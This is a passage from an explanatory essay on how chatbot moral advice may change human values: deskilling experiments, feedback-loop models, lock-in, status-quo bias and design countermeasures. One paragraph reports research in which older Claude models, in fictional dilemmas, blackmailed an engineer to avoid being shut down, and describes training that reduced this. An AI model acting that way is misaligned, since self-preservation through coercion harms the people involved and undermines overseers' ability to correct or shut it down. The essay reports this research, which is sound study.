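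- *Withholding a verdict.* They read one person's account of a quarrel and can say that they would need to hear more. The researchers leave out a fact that would decide the matter, so this is one of the few moral tests with a fairly clear right answer.
- *Acting.* They receive slightly too much money for taking part, and the researchers record who reports it.

The raters would not know which group each participant was in. They should hold different moral views, so that a participant could not lose points merely for disagreeing with them.

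Researchers already run shorter experiments of this kind to test whether teaching improves moral skill. Zia, Sabeghi and Mahmoudirad (2023), in *Problem-based learning versus reflective practice on nursing students' moral sensitivity*, randomly divided 74 nursing students into three groups, gave two of them four sessions of ethics teaching and compared their answers to a moral sensitivity questionnaire before and after. Khaghanizadeh, Koohi and colleagues (2023), in *The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making*, measured nurses' moral reasoning as well as their moral sensitivity. A questionnaire is a weaker test of whether people notice moral problems than a document with a hidden problem, because its questions remind them that ethics is the subject.

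The study would need to be much larger than these. With about 90 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, the size of the loss found in the trials with 1,222 people. To detect a difference of 0.2, which would still matter if it affected millions of users, it would need about 400 people in each group.

If only the group whose chatbot gave verdicts got worse, and was still worse two months after it stopped using the chatbot, that would be strong evidence of moral deskilling. If that group got worse but recovered, the problem would be inattention or rustiness. If no group changed, researchers could check the chat logs to see whether people had handed over many judgements without harm or hardly any.

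Even this experiment could miss the people most at risk. Adults have practised moral judgement for decades, and six months with a chatbot may not undo that. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot how to respond to every quarrel may never get the practice. It would be hard to justify giving children a chatbot that decides for them, but researchers could recruit teenagers who already rely on one and randomly assign some to go without it for a school year.

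## How human values and AI design shape each other

A chatbot's moral views come from people, because companies train it on human writing, people's ratings of answers and written principles. If the chatbot's advice then changes what users think, the next round of training data will contain the changed views. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI fit human values and defined this "alignment" as an ongoing process between people and machines. It points out that AI systems may shape human values as well as act on them.

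A one-off experiment can't show whose views will prevail in the long run as human values and AI design shape each other, or whether people will keep disagreeing.

### How values get into a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which is about 20,000 words long and describes Claude's values and character, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. The company's researchers have tested how far such training carries over to new situations.

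Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how often older Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

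Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with far less text. Claude wrote the users' questions and drafted the replies, then rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The rewriting was essential, because without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

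Training a chatbot to give good advice can improve its own conduct, at least in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the tests cover a limited set of situations and that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. Nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the results are little help in predicting how a chatbot will weigh a father's safety against his wish to stay at home, a question on which the constitution's readers might disagree.

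The written description of good behaviour can strongly affect a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description they had trained on first. So it can be misleading to say that AI is "learning from people". A small group writes the principles, and in the advice experiment Claude itself worked out what they implied for each case. Users' opinions had no obvious role.

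### From the chatbot to people and back

Experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's moral judgements through advice and conversation. It is unclear, though, how much of the change reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was still due to the chatbot two weeks later. People don't have to ask for advice to be influenced. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which an AI's writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions.

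An AI might also change people's values by telling them what their values are. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions and then gave them a fake, random assessment of their morality. People told by the "AI" that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour kidney patients with longer to live. The effect was stronger when the assessments supposedly came from expert psychologists.

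This could create its own small loop. If a chatbot tells the daughter that she is someone who puts safety first, she may start to choose accordingly. If the chatbot learns from her choices, they would then seem to confirm its description. The personal adviser that Giubilini and colleagues propose, which would track a user's values as they shift, might have this problem.

There is least evidence on whether users changed by chatbots go on to influence how later ones are trained. Companies do train chatbots on users' reactions, and Anthropic's study of chat logs found that users tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over value judgements. But none of the studies described so far traces a moral view from people into a chatbot, then to its users, and then into the next chatbot.

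### A simple model of the loop

Some arithmetic shows what the loop could do if it works. Put views about the father on a scale from 0 (always respect his wishes) to 100 (always put his safety first). Let *h* be the average human view and *m* the chatbot's. In each round of advice and retraining, people move a fraction *a* of the way towards the chatbot, and the chatbot moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the average person:

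- new *h* = *h* + *a*(*m* − *h*)
- new *m* = *m* + *b*(*h* − *m*)

Suppose people start at 40 and the chatbot at 60, with *a* = 0.1. The table compares a chatbot that learns from people (*b* = 0.3) with one that doesn't (*b* = 0).

| Round | People, if the chatbot learns | Chatbot that learns | People, if the chatbot never learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 42 | 54 | 42 |
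| 2 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 53.0 |
| In the end | 45 | 45 | 60 |

Each round adds *a*(*m* − *h*) to *h* and subtracts *b*(*m* − *h*) from *m*, so *b*·*h* + *a*·*m* stays constant. When people and the chatbot agree, both views therefore equal (*b*·*h*₀ + *a*·*m*₀)/(*a* + *b*), where *h*₀ and *m*₀ are the starting views. Here that is (12 + 6)/0.4 = 45. The chatbot moves three times as fast as people do, so it covers three-quarters of the distance between the starting views.

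#### Averages can hide a loss of disagreement

Now suppose that the daughter starts at 20, her aunt at 60, and the chatbot at 40, exactly between them. After one round the two women are at 22 and 58. Their average is still 40, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change, but the difference between them has shrunk from 40 to 36. Each round multiplies that difference by 1 − *a*, or 0.9, and after ten rounds it is about 14.

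This does not depend on *b*. A company could copy its users' average view perfectly and still reduce disagreement among them, because everyone hears the same answer.

Giving each woman her own chatbot would help preserve the difference between their views. If both chatbots start at 40 and each learns only from its user, the daughter ends at 25 and her aunt at 55, so they keep three-quarters of their original difference. However, each woman hears fewer and fewer views that she doesn't already hold.

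#### Fixed principles

Written principles change the result again. Suppose the company also pulls the chatbot back towards a fixed standard of 60, by 5% of the distance each round. People still get to about 45 within five rounds, but then they move back up, reaching about 52 after 60 rounds and eventually 60. In this model, people eventually reach any fixed standard, however weak the pull, unless the company revises it as their views change.

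#### What the model leaves out

These conclusions depend on some strong assumptions. The model puts a moral question on a single scale. It assumes that everyone consults the chatbot equally often and moves the same fraction of the way toward its view, even if they find that view repugnant. It also assumes that nobody learns from experience or from other people.

The most important assumption is probably that changes add up. If people also drift back towards their original views by a tenth of the distance each round, the difference between the daughter and her aunt stops shrinking at half its original size. Experiments with single pieces of advice suggest that *a* is above zero on some questions. We can't learn from these experiments whether the tenth piece of advice moves people as far as the first, or how quickly people drift back.

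### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) developed a different model. They define lock-in as a state in which some set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear. Their model concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether people like the father fall less often in care homes.

In a model of people who share a chatbot, each person gathers evidence over time and forms a belief with some degree of confidence. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. People then treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. As a result, they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The chatbot's next answer includes that excess confidence, and people count it again.

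In this model, people become surer as well as more alike, whereas in the simple model above they only become more alike. If their confidence grows fast enough, new evidence can no longer correct an early mistake. Let λ₁ be how much the chatbot trusts each person, λ₂ how much each person trusts the chatbot, and *N* − 1 the number of people. A trust value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually arrives at the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that the chance of anyone doing so is zero if it is above 1.

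With 100 people, trust of a little more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. This assumes that all 100 people's confidence adds up in the chatbot. If the chatbot instead treated the whole group as no more reliable than one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and people would have to trust the chatbot more than its stated confidence warranted to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust per person tends to fall as groups grow, and that some forces work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

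The proof applies less clearly to whether the daughter's promise still binds her. Qiu and colleagues suggest that even where there is no objective truth, a population could converge on harmful beliefs, giving slavery and racism as examples. They may well be right, but the proof doesn't show this, because it is about people gathering evidence on an unknown number.

### Simulated people and real users

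Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 people, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held opinions on a contested topic, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. They consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read and summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. In one run, the average rose from 0.5, close to the middle, to around 0.9.

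Averaging alone could not do this, because a chatbot that starts at the average and moves towards it would stay there. One possible explanation is that chatbots favour one side, as they typically did in the kidney study that Fetzer described. Suppose that 60% of people think the father should move, the chatbot tells everybody so, and a tenth of those who disagree change their minds each round. The majority grows to 76% after five rounds and 86% after ten, although nobody has offered a new argument.

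But the simulation mostly shows how GPT-4.1 Nano revises a paragraph after reading another one and being told how much to trust it, whereas real people can ignore the authority altogether.

The same paper looks for the loop among real users, in a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The researchers picked out concepts to do with morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were in users' messages. They made two predictions:

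- *Variety falls over time.* It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.
- *The trend turns downwards when a new version arrives*, because the new version has trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes that the researchers could study.

The second result is more interesting, because most other influences on users would change gradually rather than on the day of an update. The result was weaker when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually. In that analysis, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the main result was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

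The researchers also measured variety in the topics people raise, but they want to know about variety in what people think. If a new version of the AI is better at family problems, more users may ask it about care homes. The range of topics would then shrink, even if those users disagreed about care homes as much as ever.

### Fewer values and a preference for existing policies

The loop between human values and AI design might reduce moral diversity, which critics call "value homogenization". *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes this as the risk that language models consistently amplify some values and suppress others, reinforcing dominant views over alternatives.

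There is some evidence that AI models appeal to a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) sorted the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on the 1,618 real-life dilemmas mentioned earlier into 60 values, and found that models drew on a smaller set. A user who relied on a chatbot would therefore hear some considerations less often than if she asked other people. The study did not test whether she would then stop thinking of them herself.

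Chatbots also tend to favour whatever policy is already in place. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots recommended a policy 70% of the time when it was described as existing, but 34% of the time when the same policy was described as new. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

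The policy questions covered animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, so many of them were moral questions. The six chatbots in this part of the study behaved similarly, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. But ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because people have made plans around them and repealing them is disruptive. A gap this large is harder to justify when the stated trade-off is identical. The experiment can't separate a preference for the status quo from the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, since keeping a policy also means doing nothing.

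This bias would cause a different kind of lock-in from the simple model's. A chatbot that defends an equality law in a country that has one, but advises against the same law in a neighbouring country that doesn't, keeps each country where it is rather than pulling the two together. The study's results on cars hint at both effects. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

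Moral reformers usually begin as a minority asking for something new, so they would lose the most if voters and officials followed such advice. But the researchers tested only what chatbots recommend, not whether anyone acts on it.

### How technology changes moral concepts

People can also change what they count as consent, care or death. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology alters moral beliefs and practices. It covers changes in what people believe is right and leaves open whether the moral truth ever changes. The last column of the table applies the list to AI advice and is only illustrative.

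| What technology changes | Danaher and Sætra's example | What AI advice might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's options | Ventilators can preserve organs after the brain has stopped working | The daughter can send a tender letter that she could not have written |
| The costs of a decision | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and more people came to accept it | Advice is available at any hour, so deciding without it may come to seem careless |
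| Who people can have relationships with | Robots and AI systems may become companions | The family has to decide whether a chatbot counts as company for the father |
| What people expect of each other | Email and smartphones led people to expect prompt replies | Relatives expect a considerate answer within minutes |
| The balance of power | Buyers who could compare car prices online met more honest salespeople | The father can get help to challenge the care home's contract |
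| How people see a situation | Ultrasound images present a foetus as a possible patient | The daughter sees her aunt's anger as "manipulation" because the chatbot calls it that |

#### The ventilator and the definition of death

The ventilator is the clearest case of a technology changing a concept, that of death. Before it existed, people whose brains had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their hearts stopped, so there was little need to say which of these events was death. A ventilator could separate them by keeping the body going after the brain had stopped working, which let doctors preserve organs they would previously have lost.

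That raised the new question of whether doctors may keep a body going so that they can use its organs. According to Danaher and Sætra, most ethicists agreed that they may, preferably with prior consent. The technology also expanded the understanding of death to include brain death.

The new concept of brain death mattered as much as the machine. Removing a patient's beating heart kills them only if they are still alive, so someone who came to regard brain-dead patients as dead could accept the operation without caring any less about killing. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues more generally that concepts such as brain death help determine a technology's moral effects. A paper co-written by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel adds that new technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people unsure what morality requires, which prompts them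 to inquire.

#### Has AI advice changed a concept yet?

None of the experiments described so far shows that AI advice has changed people's moral concepts. They recorded verdicts, ratings and choices, but didn't test whether people applied a concept to new cases differently after the advice than before it.

AI could change concepts in two ways. The first is by creating cases that old concepts don't fit, as the ventilator did. If the father tells an AI agent to "sort out somewhere nice" and it accepts a place for him, has he consented to move? Is an apology still an apology if a chatbot wrote it? People will have to answer such questions even if they never ask a chatbot for moral advice.

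The advice itself can also shape users' values. A user whose chatbot often calls people "toxic" or "manipulative" might start to apply these words to conduct she would once have called thoughtless. A wider notion of manipulation could spread through millions of private conversations without anyone proposing it, whereas ethicists argued about brain death openly, and anyone who disliked the new definition could object to it.

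A sorting task like the one suggested earlier for consent could test this. For some weeks, a random half of the participants would use a chatbot that applies the word "manipulation" broadly, and the other half would use one that applies it narrowly. All participants would then read the same new quarrels and say which ones involve manipulation. If the first group found more manipulation, the advice would have changed their concept of it, or at least how readily they apply it.

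### Which designs reduce the influence

Designers can try to make people less likely to adopt a chatbot's view, or change what the chatbot tells them. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, though seldom with moral advice.

#### Asking questions

The oldest proposal is an assistant that asks questions, like the one Lara and Deckers describe. It seems not to have been tested directly against a chatbot that gives moral verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from earlier research on decisions with right answers, which *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Explanations alone did not stop people from relying too much on an AI, and sometimes made the problem worse. Making people engage with the problem before they settled on an answer helped more. A good question might get the daughter to do this,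 but she could also answer it carelessly to get to the end.

#### Offering several views

Participants in the study by Park and colleagues often chose an adviser that reached the opposite decision, so people may be more open to disagreement than designers assume. Their choices show what people would read, but not whether reading it improves their thinking.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* also tested an AI teammate that argued against the group. Groups with this contrarian used more words about care than groups without AI, with odds about 37% higher. Care was already by far the most common theme, at nearly 8% of words compared with less than 3% for any other, so this increase is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that moral language broadened modestly. The difference between contrarian and supportive AI teammates was not significant.

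Another approach is to make the chatbot's answers as varied as people's. Russo's method bases a model's answers on profiles of human values. This brought the answers 64.3% closer to human judgements by the study's measure and made the values behind them more diverse. The study did not measure how the answers affect readers.

The simple model suggests this effect could be disappointing. Suppose that in each round everyone hears the view of a randomly chosen person instead of the average view, and moves a tenth of the way towards it. The spread of opinion still shrinks by about 9% a round, compared with 10% when everyone hears the average, because someone who moves a little towards many different views ends up near their average. Showing people several views *at once* might work better, if comparing them makes people less inclined to adopt any of them. The benefit would then come from a smaller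 *a*, not from the variety itself.

#### Stating the chatbot's values

Gao and colleagues tested whether showing people an AI's values makes them rely on it less. They asked 149 people in India and the US to write short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with the help of AI suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. Seeing the chart cut the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%. It also made the texts more distinctive, but only when the chart did not compare the AI's values with the participant's own.

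This is encouraging because the chart was easy to provide and didn't interrupt anyone's work. Why it helped is less clear. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values shown in the chart, so people can't mainly have been rejecting suggestions that expressed those values. The chart may have reminded them that the suggested words weren't their own. Such a reminder might help someone writing about a holiday but do little for someone who wants to know whether she may break a promise.

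#### Warning people

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a label saying only that the adviser was an AI made no difference. Labels that described sycophancy and its effects changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. This resembles the earlier finding that people who distrust an AI adviser are still influenced by it.

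Yet warnings seem to work against chatbots that argue for a particular view. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before conversations in which a chatbot tried to change people's attitudes or beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics significantly reduced how much people's beliefs changed. But in that study, people's opinion of the chatbot changed more than their stated willingness to rely on its advice.

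The difference may arise because someone warned that a chatbot is trying to change her mind can resist by keeping the view she had, while resisting flattery would mean doubting a view she already likes. If so, warnings would protect the daughter from a chatbot that argues against her but do little against one that tells her she is right.

#### Slowing the loop or stopping it

Even a design that works each time might only slow the loop. In the simple model, halving *a* to 0.05 moves the meeting point from 45 to about 43, closer to where people started. Differences between people still shrink by half, but in about 14 rounds instead of seven. These differences last only if something keeps pulling people back towards their own views, such as the daughter's visits to her father or an aunt who tells her the chatbot is wrong.
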